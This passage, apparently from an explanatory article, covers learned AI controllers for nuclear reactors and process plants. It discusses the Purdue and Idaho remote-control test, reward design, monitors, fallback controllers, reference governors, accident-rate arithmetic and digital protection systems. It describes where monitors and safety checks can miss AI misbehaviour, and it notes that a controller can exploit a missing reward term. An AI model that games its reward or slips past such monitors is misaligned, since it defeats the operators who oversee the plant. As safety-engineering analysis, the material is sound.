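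Distance adds delay, and a controller that acts on old readings tends to overcorrect. The reactor's controller updates every second, and Purdue's researchers want the whole cycle to take less time than that. When they sent up to 2,000 encrypted signals from the reactor to the twin, the transfer took about 390 milliseconds on average. If the return trip took as long, about 220 milliseconds would remain for the calculation. A single rod command is much smaller and may travel faster, but the measurements come from Purdue and do not cover the trip to Idaho and Virginia.

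Messages can also get lost. Theos and colleagues handle this with a Kalman filter, which combines a model's prediction with each new measurement. When no measurement arrives, the filter supplies the prediction alone, which a PID controller can use for a while. The longer the gap lasts, the more the controller depends on the model being right.

### How a model learns to move a rod

INL has not published the inputs or the training of its model, beyond saying that it ran in software that simulates the reactor's physics. A reinforcement-learning controller for this task would typically receive a few numbers each second, known as the state: the measured power, the target, the rate of change and the rod's position. Its action would be a movement of the rod, say up to 1 centimetre in or out. After each action the training software calculates a reward, for example

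reward = −(power error in per cent)² − 0.1 × (rod movement in centimetres)²

The best possible reward is zero. Suppose the power is 2 per cent too high. If the rod stays where it is and the error does not change, the reward is −4. If the rod moves in by 1 centimetre and that halves the error, the reward is −1.1. A larger movement might do better in the first second but worse soon afterwards, because the delayed neutrons keep adjusting after the rod has stopped and the power may fall too low. Training therefore aims for the highest total over a whole run, usually with slightly less weight on later rewards:

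total = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, with γ just below 1

The engineer therefore chooses the reward instead of a PID loop's constants, and training finds the rule that turns states into movements. Anything missing from the reward has no effect on that rule. Without the second term in the example, the model could wear out the motor with constant small movements without losing any reward.

*Testing and Demonstration of Remote and Autonomous Control Architecture* (El-Genk and Schriener, 2026) applies soft actor-critic, a common training method, to a simulated microreactor. The method trains two networks together, an actor and a critic. The actor receives the reactor's state and produces a mean and a spread for the next action. The software draws an action at random from that distribution, so the training also covers actions to which the actor still gives a low probability. The simulator then calculates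 how the reactor responds. The critic learns to estimate the total reward that follows from a given action in a given state, and the training adjusts the actor towards actions with higher estimates. Once training ends, the controller needs only the actor.

The real reactor will differ from the simulator, but the controller can correct for some of the difference because it measures the power every second. If moving the real rod changes the power by a tenth more than in the simulator, a movement meant to remove the whole error overshoots by a tenth, and the next movement corrects most of that. But if the real rod has twice the simulated effect, each correction produces an equal error in the opposite direction and the power keeps swinging.

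At Purdue, the twin's predicted power differed from the measured power by 9.2 per cent on average over two cycles from zero to 65 per cent power and back. Theos and colleagues mainly blame errors in the estimated strength of the control rods and errors passed from one model to the next. They also trained a network to predict how neutrons are distributed through the core. Its predictions differed from the simulation by an average of 3.6 per cent, but from measurements with gold foils by 17.8 per cent. The two comparisons cover different parts of the reactor, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the network's agreement with the simulation would have been a poor guide to its agreement with the reactor.

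### The results so far

INL reports that the team smoothed out small power fluctuations and held the reactor steady, and that nobody at Purdue had to move a control rod by hand. It gives no figures for the power changes commanded, the tracking error, the delay or the duration. It mentions no failures, but without a duration we can't judge how strongly that supports the system's reliability. Even eight hours without a failure would rule out only failure rates above about one every 2 hours and 40 minutes, by the calculation applied to the Yokkaichi column.

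The announcement also does not compare the two stages, so nothing published shows that the learned model held the power better than the ordinary loop. The closest comparison comes from a related project on predictive control, in which the controller uses a model to simulate several sequences of moves, carries out the first move of the best one, and repeats. *Autonomous Operation of Advanced Reactors* (Agarwal, 2025) gives results for a simulated PUR-1. The table shows the mean squared tracking error, with the number of control actions in brackets.

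| Seconds between actions | PID | Predictive control with fitted equations | Predictive control with a neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000033 (177) | 0.000108 (18) | 0.000612 (565) |
| 5 | 0.000052 (110) | 0.000120 (36) | 2.090680 (54) |
| 10 | 0.000480 (45) | 0.000144 (30) | 0.001281 (244) |
| 20 | 0.000976 (24) | 0.000637 (17) | 0.000948 (132) |

PID tracked the target best when it could act every second or every five seconds. Predictive control with fitted equations tracked it better at longer intervals and needed fewer movements at every interval. The neural network's error at five seconds is about 40,000 times PID's. This may be a misprint, or the network may have lost control of the simulated reactor in that run. Agarwal's slides do not explain the figure and describe the neural network's performance as comparable. If the figure is real, a plant could not use this controller,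 even though it works at one and ten seconds.

### What the model could not touch

According to Purdue's description of the test bed, the learned model could read the reactor's measurements and command one weak auxiliary rod. It could not move the three main control rods, change the trip limits or hold off a trip. The data diode blocks any command to the reactor's own control system. The operators kept control of the main rods and could use them to cancel the auxiliary rod's effect, as they did when Purdue measured that rod's strength.

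INL says the reactor's safety systems "always have the final say". These systems work by cutting the current to the electromagnets that hold up PUR-1's two safety rods. When the current stops, gravity drops the rods into the core. Three measuring channels can each cut the current if the power gets too high, and two channels can do so if the power rises too fast. Radiation monitors, an invalid detector signal and a switch on the operator's console can also cut it. If the back-up power supply fails, the magnets release the rods without any command.

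The BWRX-300's protection system needs two of its three divisions to signal a trip, but at PUR-1 one channel is enough. If each of the three high-power channels missed one demand in 100 and the failures were unrelated, all three would miss the same demand once in a million. Tripping on a single channel also causes more spurious trips, but these are much less of a problem at a teaching reactor than at a power station.

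Purdue's licence application considered the worst thing the control system could do, which was to pull every rod out instantly. It assumed a starting power of 18 kilowatts, 50% above the licensed maximum. The power would grow 2.7-fold each second, reaching 48.9 kilowatts after one second, or 89.2 kilowatts if the trip came 0.6 seconds late. Purdue found that even at the higher power, the water at the fuel plate it analysed would not begin to boil.

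The calculation leaves out the sudden jump in power that comes before the steady growth, so it is less reassuring than it looks. For the 0.6 per cent of reactivity that Purdue assumed, the jump alone would multiply the power about fivefold, to nearly 90 kilowatts. However, real motors cannot move rods instantly, interlocks prevent anyone from raising two at once, and the auxiliary rod causes only small changes in reactivity.

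The safety systems act only when a measurement reaches its limit; they do not check each command from the learned model. A model that made the power swing below that limit would therefore not trip the reactor. The operators, or limits in the control software, would have to stop the swings.

### Purdue's semi-autonomous controller

In a separate project at Purdue, the software instead forecasts the result of each possible action before choosing one. Stylianos Chatzidakis, PUR-1's associate director, leads the project with funding from the US Department of Energy. Chatzidakis (2023) gave its goal as autonomous control of PUR-1 from a remote station, but Chatzidakis (2025) described the goal as "semi-autonomous control".

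In the design that Chatzidakis (2026) describes, one set of models identifies what the reactor is doing, such as starting up or running at constant power, and checks for suspicious readings. Fixed rules limit which control actions the software can evaluate. A transformer, the type of network behind large language models, forecasts how the reactor would respond to each remaining action. The software discards any action that would break a safety limit and scores the others with fuzzy logic, which turns graded judgements such as "slightly too high" into numbers. It then picks the highest-scoring action.

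An engineer can inspect each step of this process, including the actions that the software rejected, which is much harder with a network that only outputs a rod movement. But the safety check depends on the transformer's forecast, so it will allow a harmful movement if the transformer wrongly predicts that it is harmless. Chatzidakis's 2025 plan addressed part of this problem by testing the controller on a physics model while a trained network made the forecasts, then swapping the two, so that the same error would not appear in both the forecasts and the simulated reactor.

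The 2026 slides show tests in which power had to follow a changing demand, and others in which an attacker added false values to sensor readings. A small constant bias is a particular problem because, if a power reading is 5 per cent too low, even a controller that works correctly will hold the reactor about 5 per cent above its target. Chatzidakis presents the results as charts without error figures, and notes that the amount of abnormal data can limit how well such models are trained.

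### Larger reactors in simulation

El-Genk and Schriener's work belongs to the same project. Their simulated reactor would use liquid sodium as its coolant and produce 1 to 10 megawatts of heat, up to 1,000 times as much as PUR-1. The trained network withdrew the control rods during start-up and kept their positions within 1.6 per cent of the target values. After the team loaded the network onto a programmable logic controller, an industrial computer used to run real control loops, the positions stayed within 0.7 per cent. Students at Purdue also started up the simulated reactor remotely while the model ran in New Mexico. These tests compared the network with a conventional proportional-derivative controller, so close agreement shows that the network can do about as well as existing technology.

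The same team had earlier trained a network on labelled examples (supervised learning). Its predictions were very accurate, but it controlled the simulated reactor so poorly in real time that the team abandoned it. This was probably because small errors add up. A slightly wrong rod position leads to a reactor state that the examples did not include, where the next prediction is worse. Reinforcement learning avoids some of this problem because training includes the states that result from the network's own mistakes.

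The same risk applies to *behaviour cloning*, which trains a fast network to copy a slower controller. *Accelerating Nonlinear MPC by Behavior Cloning with Separated Timescales* (2026) uses it for load following, in which a power reactor changes its output to match demand. This is difficult because the reactor responds on two timescales. Power and rod positions change quickly, but xenon, a fission product that absorbs neutrons strongly, builds up and decays over hours. The simulated controller looks 30 minutes ahead, during which fast changes in power hardly affect the xenon. It outputs a change in the boron content of the cooling water, which a human operator would carry out.

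*Accelerating Full-Scale Nonlinear Model Predictive Control via Surrogate Dynamics Optimization* (2026) also simulates a full-size pressurised water reactor, but with the speed of the control rods as the output. Its method is meant to speed up an existing tool that gives recommendations to operators. Two other studies apply reinforcement learning to smaller designs. *Nuclear Microreactor Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Tunkle, Abdulraheem and colleagues, 2025) uses it to turn the control drums of a microreactor. *A Digital Twin Framework for Generation-IV Reactors* (2025) uses it to set the power of a salt-cooled reactor and schedule maintenance of its pumps.

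According to *Agentic Physical AI toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems* (2025), most studies of learned reactor control report the tracking error on a single run, or how closely the outputs match a reference, and few report reliability across many independent scenarios. A safety case needs evidence of that reliability, and engineers can gather it by simulating thousands of start-ups overnight. But those simulations don't provide evidence about problems that nobody thought to simulate. At PUR-1, for instance, the ultrasonic sensor that measures the auxiliary rod's position picked up reflections from nearby objects and gave occasional false readings, so Purdue's team had to move the sensor and filter its signal.

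### From ten kilowatts to a power plant

The July experiment provides evidence about such problems that none of the simulations can, because the learned model worked on a real chain reaction, with real sensors and a long communication link. It made small corrections around a steady power.

PUR-1 also tolerates mistakes about as well as any reactor can. Radioactive decay gives off about 600 watts just after shutdown from full power, compared with roughly 180 megawatts in a large power reactor. In experiments that Theos and colleagues cite, the water near the pool's surface warmed by only about 0.2°C an hour. The 2017 licence application limits the reactor's spare reactivity to 0.6 per cent, less than the 0.75 per cent share of delayed neutrons. Even with every control rod out, the chain reaction would therefore still depend on delayed neutrons.

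A power reactor is easier to control than PUR-1 in one respect. As its fuel heats up, it absorbs more neutrons, which tends to steady the power. PUR-1 hardly heats up, so this effect is weak there. But a power reactor's temperature also links it to its coolant, steam system and turbine, each with its own delays, and xenon can upset the neutron balance hours after a power change. A model trained to correct small fluctuations at PUR-1 would not have learned anything about these delays or xenon effects.

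It is also unclear whether a power plant needs a learned model for this job. The University of Michigan's *Nuclear microreactor controller offers autonomous load following* (2025) describes a predictive controller that handled load following in simulation without any AI, and presents its easily explained mathematics as essential for passing regulatory review. The industry seems to have similar reservations. In preliminary survey results that Agarwal reports, 64 per cent of respondents were uncomfortable with AI as part of a nuclear plant's autonomous control system, and only 13 per cent were comfortable with it. A published comparison of the two July stages, including their errors and interventions over a long run, would help show whether the learned model offers enough to justify the extra proof. Purdue already has a PID controller for the same rod, which could be kept ready to take over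 during such a trial.

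## Keeping a proven controller beside or beneath the learned one

A plant's owner can keep an ordinary controller ready to take over from the learned model, as Purdue could with its PID algorithm. The owner then has to show that another device detects the model's bad actions in time and that the ordinary controller can correct their effects, rather than that the model always acts correctly.

Winther and Fredriksen (2025), of Norway's Institute for Energy Technology, turn this idea into a general proposal in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*. They distinguish between making an AI system safe and using it safely. They think researchers put too much effort into the first, when the second would often be enough and is much easier to prove.

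### Safe AI and the safe use of AI

If safety depends on the AI itself, the AI needs evidence as strong as that required for any other safety-critical software. Testing alone cannot provide it, so engineers must also understand or restrict what happens inside the AI. They might choose a simpler technique that they can verify, control how the model develops during training, or check each output against rules. Winther and Fredriksen point out that all of these measures limit the abilities that made the AI desirable.

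Using AI safely means giving other equipment the job of preventing harm and treating the AI as a black box. In Winther and Fredriksen's example, a car's adaptive cruise control can use AI to drive more smoothly because a separate function, which can work with radar and simple rules, prevents collisions. ISO's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), a technical report on functional safety, covers both AI inside a safety function and non-AI safety functions that protect AI-controlled equipment.

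An AI that behaves unexpectedly will still trigger the safety functions occasionally. Winther and Fredriksen call this a reliability problem, which they prefer to a safety problem because demonstrating reliability usually requires much less rigorous evidence.

### Adding AI to a plant that has a separate trip

In their preferred scenario, the plant already has a control system that works fairly well and an independent safety function, as nuclear plants do. Engineers leave both in place and add the AI and a monitor. In every cycle, the monitor selects whether the AI or the old controller runs the process next.

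Take the tank from earlier, with a setpoint of 2.00 metres. Suppose a separate system trips the reactor if the level falls to 1.50 metres, and the monitor's lower bound is 1.80 metres. Once a second, the following happens:

1. Sensors measure the level and the flow.
2. The monitor compares the level with its bounds. If the level is inside them, it selects the AI for the next cycle, and if not, it selects the old PID controller.
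3. The selected controller calculates a valve position and the valve moves.
4. The level responds, and the cycle starts again.

The trip has its own sensor and acts at 1.50 metres whichever controller is in charge.

This monitor checks the AI's effect on the plant rather than its commands. The AI could move the valve in a way no engineer would have chosen, and the monitor would not intervene as long as the level stayed acceptable. A monitor of this kind could also deal with a model that makes the power swing without reaching the trip limit, a problem the safety systems at PUR-1 would miss.

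The bound has to leave the old controller enough time. If the level is falling when the PID takes over, and the PID slows the fall steadily until it stops, then

further loss of level = ½ × speed of fall × time needed to stop it

If the water level is falling at 1 centimetre a second and takes 10 seconds to stop, it drops another 5 centimetres, to 1.75 metres. At 10 centimetres a second it would drop another 50, and the reactor would trip before the level stopped falling. A better monitor would hand over earlier when the level is falling fast.

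The old controller must also be ready to take over. While the AI controls the valve, the PID's integral term keeps accumulating error that the PID can't correct. If the AI has kept the level 5 centimetres above the PID's setpoint for an hour, the PID may begin by closing the valve, which would make a falling level drop faster. Engineers usually prevent this by making the standby controller track the actual valve position. The monitor also needs a rule for returning control to the AI, or it may switch back and forth every second at the boundary.

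For safety, Winther and Fredriksen would require the owner only to show that the AI and the monitor cannot affect the trip. They expect no serious difficulty, because the owner has already shown this for the old control system. The extra work is in developing the monitor and documenting the added independence. They would even let the AI keep learning while it runs, because the safety argument does not depend on how the AI works. NCC Group accepts continued learning only where the plant can tolerate any behaviour the AI might later acquire. The two positions agree if the trip can cope with any such behaviour.

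Such designs are known collectively as run-time assurance. An aviation standard that Winther and Fredriksen cite describes how to use simpler, verified functions to keep the behaviour of a complex, not fully verified function within bounds. The assurance then comes far more from checks during operation than from proof at the design stage.

### When the old controller is the only protection

Their other scenario has no independent safety function. The old control logic keeps the process safe as part of its ordinary work, and engineers want to add AI to it. The switching works as before, but if it fails, no trip follows. Winther and Fredriksen say the owner must then support three claims:

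1. The monitor detects that the plant has left its defined bounds, and hands over to the old controller before the plant becomes unsafe.
2. The old controller, once in charge, can keep the plant out of an unsafe state.
3. Neither the AI nor the monitor can make the old controller fail at this task.

For the first two claims they point to existing mathematics, such as control barrier functions. A barrier function measures how much margin is left, and the rule attached to it allows the margin to shrink only slowly when little remains. If a level below 1.50 metres is unsafe, the rule for the tank could be

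speed of fall ≤ 0.1 per second × (level − 1.50 metres)

The rule lets the level fall at up to 5 centimetres a second at 2.00 metres, but at only 1 centimetre a second at 1.60 metres. If the level stays within these limits, it can approach 1.50 metres but never drop below it. The monitor hands over to the proven controller when the level is about to fall faster than the rule allows. The proof also requires that the valve can slow the fall enough to meet the limit. If the plant draws more water than the fully open valve can supply, no controller can keep the level from falling.

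The second claim is hard to establish, even if the old controller has run for twenty years without trouble. Nearly all of that record comes from ordinary conditions, but the controller will now take over only when the plant is close to its limits. The record is therefore weak evidence that the controller can do its new job, and engineers would have to test it from the states in which the AI might leave the plant. For the third claim, they would have to look for anything the systems share. An AI that overloads a common processor could delay the old controller, and a faulty level sensor could give the AI, the monitor and the old controller the same wrong reading.

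Under IEC 61508, a learned component can count as unrelated to safety once an independent monitor protects against its failures. But according to *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020), developers must then build the monitor to the safety integrity level originally assigned to the learned component. ONR has a similar rule for nuclear plants, where equipment that stops a fault from spreading to a higher-class system belongs to that higher class. The strict requirements then apply to a device that compares a few numbers with fixed limits, which engineers know how to verify, instead of to the learned component.

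Winther and Fredriksen think this scenario can work in many situations, depending mainly on how fast the process can change. They still prefer an independent safety function.

### Letting the AI choose only the setpoint

Both scenarios involve a handover, which takes time and can go wrong. Engineers can avoid it by leaving the old controller permanently in charge of the valve and letting the AI choose only the controller's target. On the tank, the AI might propose any setpoint, but a few lines of ordinary software keep the target between 1.95 and 2.05 metres and limit its change to 1 centimetre a minute. The PID then holds the level at that target as before.

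The safety argument for this arrangement is what NCC Group calls tolerance of the AI's behaviour. The owner shows that the plant is safe for every output the AI can produce, so nobody has to decide whether a particular output is correct. Either conventional software or hardware can impose the bounds, for instance a valve that physically cannot open beyond a certain flow. NCC Group thinks the owner can feasibly show this only when the outputs are simple or physically constrained, and the owner must cover all permitted combinations of them. The order of the outputs also matters. Every setpoint between 1.95 and 2.05 metres may be harmless by itself, but an AI that alternated between the two extremes at the wrong frequency could make the level oscillate. The limit on the rate of change is meant to prevent this.

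NCC Group adds that a random number generator would pass the same test. Bounds can make the AI's failures tolerable, but the owner must still justify choosing the AI over a conventional method.

Researchers at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States have developed a more flexible version, in which the limits depend on the state of the plant. Dave, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Design of a Supervisory Control System for Autonomous Operation of Advanced Reactors*, divide the control system into two layers. PID controllers in the lower layer move the rods and pumps. In the upper layer, an algorithm called a reference governor receives requests for a new power level and decides how much of each request to pass down:

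permitted setpoint = previous setpoint + κ × (requested setpoint − previous setpoint)

The factor κ lies between 0 (reject the request) and 1 (accept it in full). If the setpoint is 80 per cent power, the request is 60 per cent and κ is 0.25, the PID controller receives 75 per cent. To choose κ, the governor uses a model of the plant to predict whether keeping the new setpoint in force would cross any limit.

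The team tested the design on a simulated 320-megawatt reactor cooled by molten salt. They requested a drop from 100 to 60 per cent power at 5 per cent a minute. Three PID controllers managed the reactor power and the temperatures at the core's inlet and outlet, but nothing directly controlled the temperatures in the second salt circuit, which carries the heat away. Large swings in those temperatures strain the metal. Without the governor, the salt entering the heat exchanger on that side cooled by about 2.2°C and the salt leaving it warmed by about 6°C.

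With the governor in place, the team set a minimum temperature of 428.23°C for the entering salt. The governor stopped the power reduction about 347 seconds into the run, while the salt was still above the limit, because its model predicted that the temperature would keep falling for some time. At 700 seconds the team lowered the limit by 0.25°C, and the governor let the power drop further. When they added noise to the sensor readings, the governor became more conservative. Operators could bypass it and command the PID controllers directly, and the design leaves reactor trips to the separate protection system.

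The requests in that study could come from an operator or the electricity grid. *A Digital Twin Framework for Generation-IV Reactors* places a reinforcement-learning model above the same kind of governor. The model proposes power levels that balance demand against wear on the pumps, the governor checks them against two minimum flow rates and a maximum temperature, and PID controllers act on the result. In one demonstration, the governor cut back a requested schedule that would have made the salt too hot. But the governor's simplified model of the plant slightly underestimated the temperature during power changes, and the temperature still crossed the limit in the detailed simulation.

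A governor therefore protects the plant only as well as its model predicts the plant's behavior. Argonne National Laboratory's *AI/ML Advanced Reactor*, which describes layered control for a sodium-cooled reactor, names uncertainty in the plant models as the challenge. Engineers can leave a margin for the model's error if they know how large that error can get. Fixed limits need no prediction while the plant runs, but engineers have to set them for the worst conditions, so they are stricter than necessary most of the time.

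The layered arrangement suits what nuclear regulators look for. In *Can We Use Machine Learning to Control Nuclear Power Plants?* (2023), Farber, a researcher at Idaho National Laboratory, says they want determinism, simplicity, explainability and verifiability, and notes that learned controllers have no history of verifiable stability. Farber would use conventional high-performance methods for direct control and confine machine learning to the supervisory layer, where it carries less risk, though many research questions remain open even there.

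The drawback is that the AI can improve only what a setpoint can influence. The column at Yokkaichi may have been a bad candidate, since adjusting the setpoints of its PID loops had already failed.

### What a monitor can check

NCC Group divides automatic monitors into three kinds according to what they observe. The examples in the table apply them to the tank.

| Monitor | What it checks | Example on the tank | Main weakness |
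|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | Whether the AI's inputs and surroundings are within the range it was built for | Outflow is between 20 and 80 per cent of maximum | The true range may be hard to define, and the training data may cover it unevenly |
| Health | Signs of trouble inside the AI | The network gives a low confidence score | The score usually comes from the AI or depends on it |
| Behaviour | Whether the AI's outputs stay within safe bounds | The valve command changes by no more than 5 points a second | Nobody can list every wrong output, and tight bounds remove much of the AI's benefit |

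An environment monitor works best when the inputs are a few physical quantities, because it is easy to check that a flow is in range but much harder to check that a camera image has the right lighting. Even with numerical inputs, each reading can be normal while the combination is absent from the network's training data. Software that detects such unfamiliar inputs has to be trained on the same data, so it shares many of the AI's problems, and NCC Group advises against relying on it heavily.

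Health monitors are even weaker as safety equipment. A network can give a high confidence score to a wrong answer, and NCC Group warns engineers not to treat the score as a probability or use it in reliability calculations. The score might serve as an early warning, but it is poor evidence for a safety case.

Behaviour monitors are the easiest to make independent of the AI, but their bounds are difficult to choose. NCC Group distinguishes the region in which the plant is safe from the region in which tests have shown the AI to be effective. Normal operation should stay inside both. The tank might be safe at any level from 1.50 to 2.50 metres, while tests have shown the AI to be effective only between 1.80 and 2.20. If the level leaves the narrower range but stays within the wider one, the plant is still safe, but there is no longer a good reason to leave the AI in charge. Winther and Fredriksen's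 monitor does a similar job by measuring the plant's response, so it also catches harmful outputs that nobody thought to prohibit. But it acts later than a monitor that blocks a command before it reaches the valve.

*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) proposes three measures for a monitor: the safety it adds, the hazard that remains despite it, and the performance lost when it interrupts the system. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) applies these measures to monitors for a network that helps an aircraft land using a camera. Different types of monitor caught largely different problems, so combining them added nearly as much safety as the sum of their separate gains. But each additional monitor also made the system unavailable more often.

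The consequences of a false alarm that interrupts the AI controller depend on the fallback. If a good PID controller is in reserve, the plant keeps running without the AI's savings. If the only response is to shut down, the plant loses production and the shutdown puts a demand on the safety systems.

### What happens to the accident rate

Multiplying the demands per year by the probability of failure on demand, as before, tests Winther and Fredriksen's claim that the AI poses a reliability problem and not a safety problem. Suppose a shutdown system fails once in 10,000 demands. With the old controller, the plant needs it once a year, so it fails to stop the reactor about once in 10,000 years. Now a learned controller misbehaves and the plant needs the shutdown system ten times a year. The expected failure comes once in 1,000 years. The accident rate has risen tenfold, although nobody has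 touched the shutdown system and it is exactly as good as before. (In a real plant, further lines of defence would stop many of these failures from becoming accidents, but the tenfold increase would carry through to them.)

ONR makes the same point in its guide for inspectors, writing that the demand rate on the safety systems "represents a direct contributor to the resulting accident frequency". It also expects the owner to treat major spurious failures of a complex control system as possible starting points of accidents. The draft revision of ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* keeps the rule against excessive demands and applies it to normal operation as well as to faults, so a learned controller could break the rule even while working as its designers intended. ONR consulted on the draft from 27 July to 18 September 2026 and expected to publish the final version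 in December (*Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles*, 2026).

Winther and Fredriksen say that safety may be affected to some extent, and they include the monitor and the old controller to keep the AI from triggering the safety function. How much that helps depends on how often the pair fails. In the example, the AI causes nine extra demands on it a year unless the monitor and the old controller intervene successfully.

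| Arrangement | Demands on the shutdown system per year | Shutdown system fails when needed |
|---|---|---|
| Old controller only | 1 | Once in 10,000 years |
| AI without a monitor | 10 | Once in 1,000 years |
| AI, with a monitor and old controller that fail 3 times in 10 | 3.7 | Once in about 2,700 years |
| AI, with a monitor and old controller that fail once in 100 | 1.09 | Once in about 9,200 years |

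The third row uses ONR's default failure probability of about 0.3, and the accident rate is still nearly four times what it was before the upgrade. To bring it close to the old figure, the owner would have to show that the monitor and the old controller together fail only about once in 100 times. That is far easier than proving one failure in 10,000, but it is still a safety claim that needs evidence.

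The reliability requirement is much stricter where there is no separate trip. If the AI misbehaves nine times a year and the target is one accident in 10,000 years, the monitor and the old controller together may fail only once in 90,000 times. That is a much lower failure rate than the one in 10,000 that ONR sets as the limit for a single computer-based system. This arrangement would therefore be hard to defend for a hazard as serious as a reactor's unless the owner could prove that the AI hardly ever misbehaved. It is more plausible for a process in which the worst result is a spoiled batch or a damaged pump.

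These figures assume independence, meaning that the shutdown system is no more likely to fail when the AI causes the demand than at any other time. A shared sensor or power supply could break this assumption. So could an AI that drives the plant into a condition the trip wasn't designed to handle, for example by making the level fall faster than the trip can respond. Suppose such a dependence defeats the shutdown system in one of every 1,000 demands caused by the AI. The nine extra demands then add 0.009 failures a year, and the total rises from once in 1,000 years to once in 100, the same tenfold rise that the extra demands cause under independence.

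Training a learned controller further does not necessarily make the whole system safer. Terrosi, Bondavalli and Strigini (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, simulated a self-driving car with a learned controller and a separate safety monitor. They found that improving the controller could make the monitor less effective, and that further training could make the car as a whole less safe even as the controller itself became safer.

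An invented example shows how this can happen. A controller makes ten dangerous mistakes a year and the monitor catches nine, so one gets through. Training then removes six of the mistakes, all of which the monitor would have caught. The monitor catches three of the remaining four, so one still gets through. If the training also introduced a new mistake that the monitor misses, the controller would make only five mistakes, but two would get through. Winther and Fredriksen argue that it does not matter for safety whether the AI keeps learning, because their design treats it as a black box. These results suggest that it can matter, at least for the monitor. A trip that measures one physical quantity is less exposed to this problem than a monitor that has to recognise hazards in traffic, but the owner would still have to check how each new version of the AI affects the number and kind of demands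 on the trip.

The claim is right about where the strictest evidence is needed, because with an independent trip, nobody has to prove that the AI fails less than once in 10,000 times. But the claim is wrong if it means that the AI's reliability doesn't affect safety.

### Clever outputs and missing fallbacks

Winther and Fredriksen acknowledge that a monitor checking the AI's outputs will discard any that break its rules, including some that are better than anything a conventional controller would have produced. The monitor's rules therefore limit how well the AI can perform.

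The objection is strong when the rules describe how people have always done the job. At Yokkaichi, a monitor based on the operators' habits would probably have blocked the unexpected valve moves that made the AI worth having. The objection is much weaker when the rules are limits on what the plant can withstand, such as level and pressure, because the AI can then reach an acceptable state by any route. This works only if the plant changes slowly enough for the monitor to observe the effect of a command before intervening. In a fast process, engineers have to check commands before they take effect and accept that some good ones will be blocked.

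Checking an answer can also be easier than finding it. NCC Group suggests testing a planned sequence of actions on a digital twin before the plant carries it out. The AI can then search widely for an unusual solution, and a conventional simulation only has to check whether that solution is safe. This gives the AI more freedom than fixed rules would, but it has the same problem as the governor, because the simulation may be wrong just when the plan is unusual.

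More basically, NCC Group doubts that a conventional system will usually be available as a fallback, because people turn to AI for tasks they cannot specify well enough to program. The AI would therefore probably have to hand over to a person, which has its own difficulties. Winther and Fredriksen assume that a conventional system is available, since they write about upgrading an existing plant, which already has a working controller. They do not cover interaction between people and AI.

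Winther and Fredriksen are right about water level and reactor power, since reactors have conventional controllers for both and an owner could keep them in place. NCC Group's doubt was justified at Yokkaichi, where the only fallback was an operator setting the valves by hand, and it would also be justified for a robot that finds its way through a damaged building by camera. The best fallbacks exist where the old controller already does the job well and AI has the least to add.

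A fallback only has to bring the plant to a safe condition and keep it there, so it does not have to match the AI. Simple equipment can often do this even when it cannot do the full task. For example, it can cut off the heat to a distillation column, and it can usually stop a robot. In a power reactor, the simple action is a trip, which puts a demand on the shutdown system and then on the cooling that must remove the decay heat. A controller that could lower the power gently and hold it at the lower level would be a better fallback, and the owner could design and test it for that task alone.

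## AI in the emergency shutdown loop

A learned component inside the shutdown loop would have much less protection against its errors than a learned controller elsewhere in the plant, so its owner would need much stronger evidence that it is safe. How much stronger depends on whether the component is allowed only to trigger a trip or also to block one, because an unneeded trip mostly costs money, while blocking a needed one could lead to an accident.

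### From a sensor to falling rods

The Oconee power station in South Carolina has three pressurised water reactors, each with a protection system of four channels. The system repeats the following steps all day:

1. In each channel, a sensor measures a quantity such as the pressure of the water that cools the core.
2. The channel's electronics turn the signal into a number and compare it with a fixed limit.
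3. If the number is past the limit, the channel votes to trip.
4. When two of the four channels vote to trip, breakers cut the power to the control-rod drives and the rods drop into the core.

NEI Magazine reports that the four channels are physically separate, each has its own power source, and a loss of power trips the reactor. If each channel independently fails one time in 100, a two-out-of-three vote misses about three trips in 10,000. A two-out-of-four vote misses about four in a million, because three channels must fail together. Technicians can also test one channel while the other three keep working.

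The comparison in step 2 is simple enough that an engineer can write it in one line and test it just below and just above the limit. Some trips need more calculation. The Palo Verde and Waterford plants, for instance, have digital core protection calculators, which combine several measurements to estimate how close the fuel is to overheating. But engineers also wrote the equations these calculators use, and a reviewer can check them one at a time.

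A separate set of channels at Oconee starts the emergency cooling. These channels don't start it when they lose power, presumably because injecting cold water into a healthy reactor is itself a disturbance. A learned component that handled both shutdown and emergency cooling would therefore have no single output that was safe whenever it failed.

### Approving ordinary software at Oconee

Oconee's original protection equipment was analogue and dated from the 1970s. The plant's owner, Duke Energy, wanted to replace it with Teleperm XS, a digital system from the French company Areva. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had cleared Teleperm XS in May 2000 as a system that American plants could apply to use.

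Duke applied in 2006 but withdrew because Areva was still designing the plant's software and hardware, and the NRC wanted to review final documents. Duke applied again in January 2008 and received approval two years later, after 142 document submissions, 16 supplements and four audits. NRC (2010) described it as the first approval of an integrated digital protection system at an American nuclear plant.

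NEI Magazine blames the slow review mainly on Duke and Areva, which had departed from the commission's guidance without giving enough information about their alternatives. Areva, for example, wanted to check the software with its own simulation tool. The commission had never reviewed the tool and would not accept it in place of the usual validation tests, so the two sides agreed on factory tests of the finished system. A learned component would make this problem worse, because its developers would probably need a simulator for training as well as testing.

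The commission's greatest technical concern was common-cause failure, in which all the redundant channels fail because they share a software error. It had concluded from experience that good quality assurance alone did not reliably prevent this. British and Finnish regulators had required hardwired back-ups to the digital systems at Sizewell B and Olkiluoto 3. Oconee's new design included separate systems for starting high-pressure and low-pressure water injection.

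The commission's approval came with 40 items for inspectors to follow up, according to Nuclear News' *Duke Upgrades to Digital I&C at Oconee* (2011). Simulator training and testing then showed that the added back-ups could change how operators should run the systems. The designers had also not fully considered how to test the equipment while it was in service. The commission missed this in its review because the test procedures were not yet available. Duke installed the system on the first reactor in spring 2011, and Nuclear News puts its cost at $250 million.

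Digital protection systems were already running in France, Japan, South Korea and several other countries, so some of the difficulty came from Oconee being the first in the United States. The review still took two years, even though engineers could specify in advance the software's correct response to any reading, which is usually impossible for a trained network.

### Idaho's 2021 study

*Considerations regarding the Use of Computer Vision Machine Learning* (Al Rashdan, Shaffer and colleagues, 2021) compares machine learning with the American rules for digital safety equipment. The team, led from Idaho National Laboratory, chose two uses of image recognition, one to read dials through a camera and one to look for fire or smoke.

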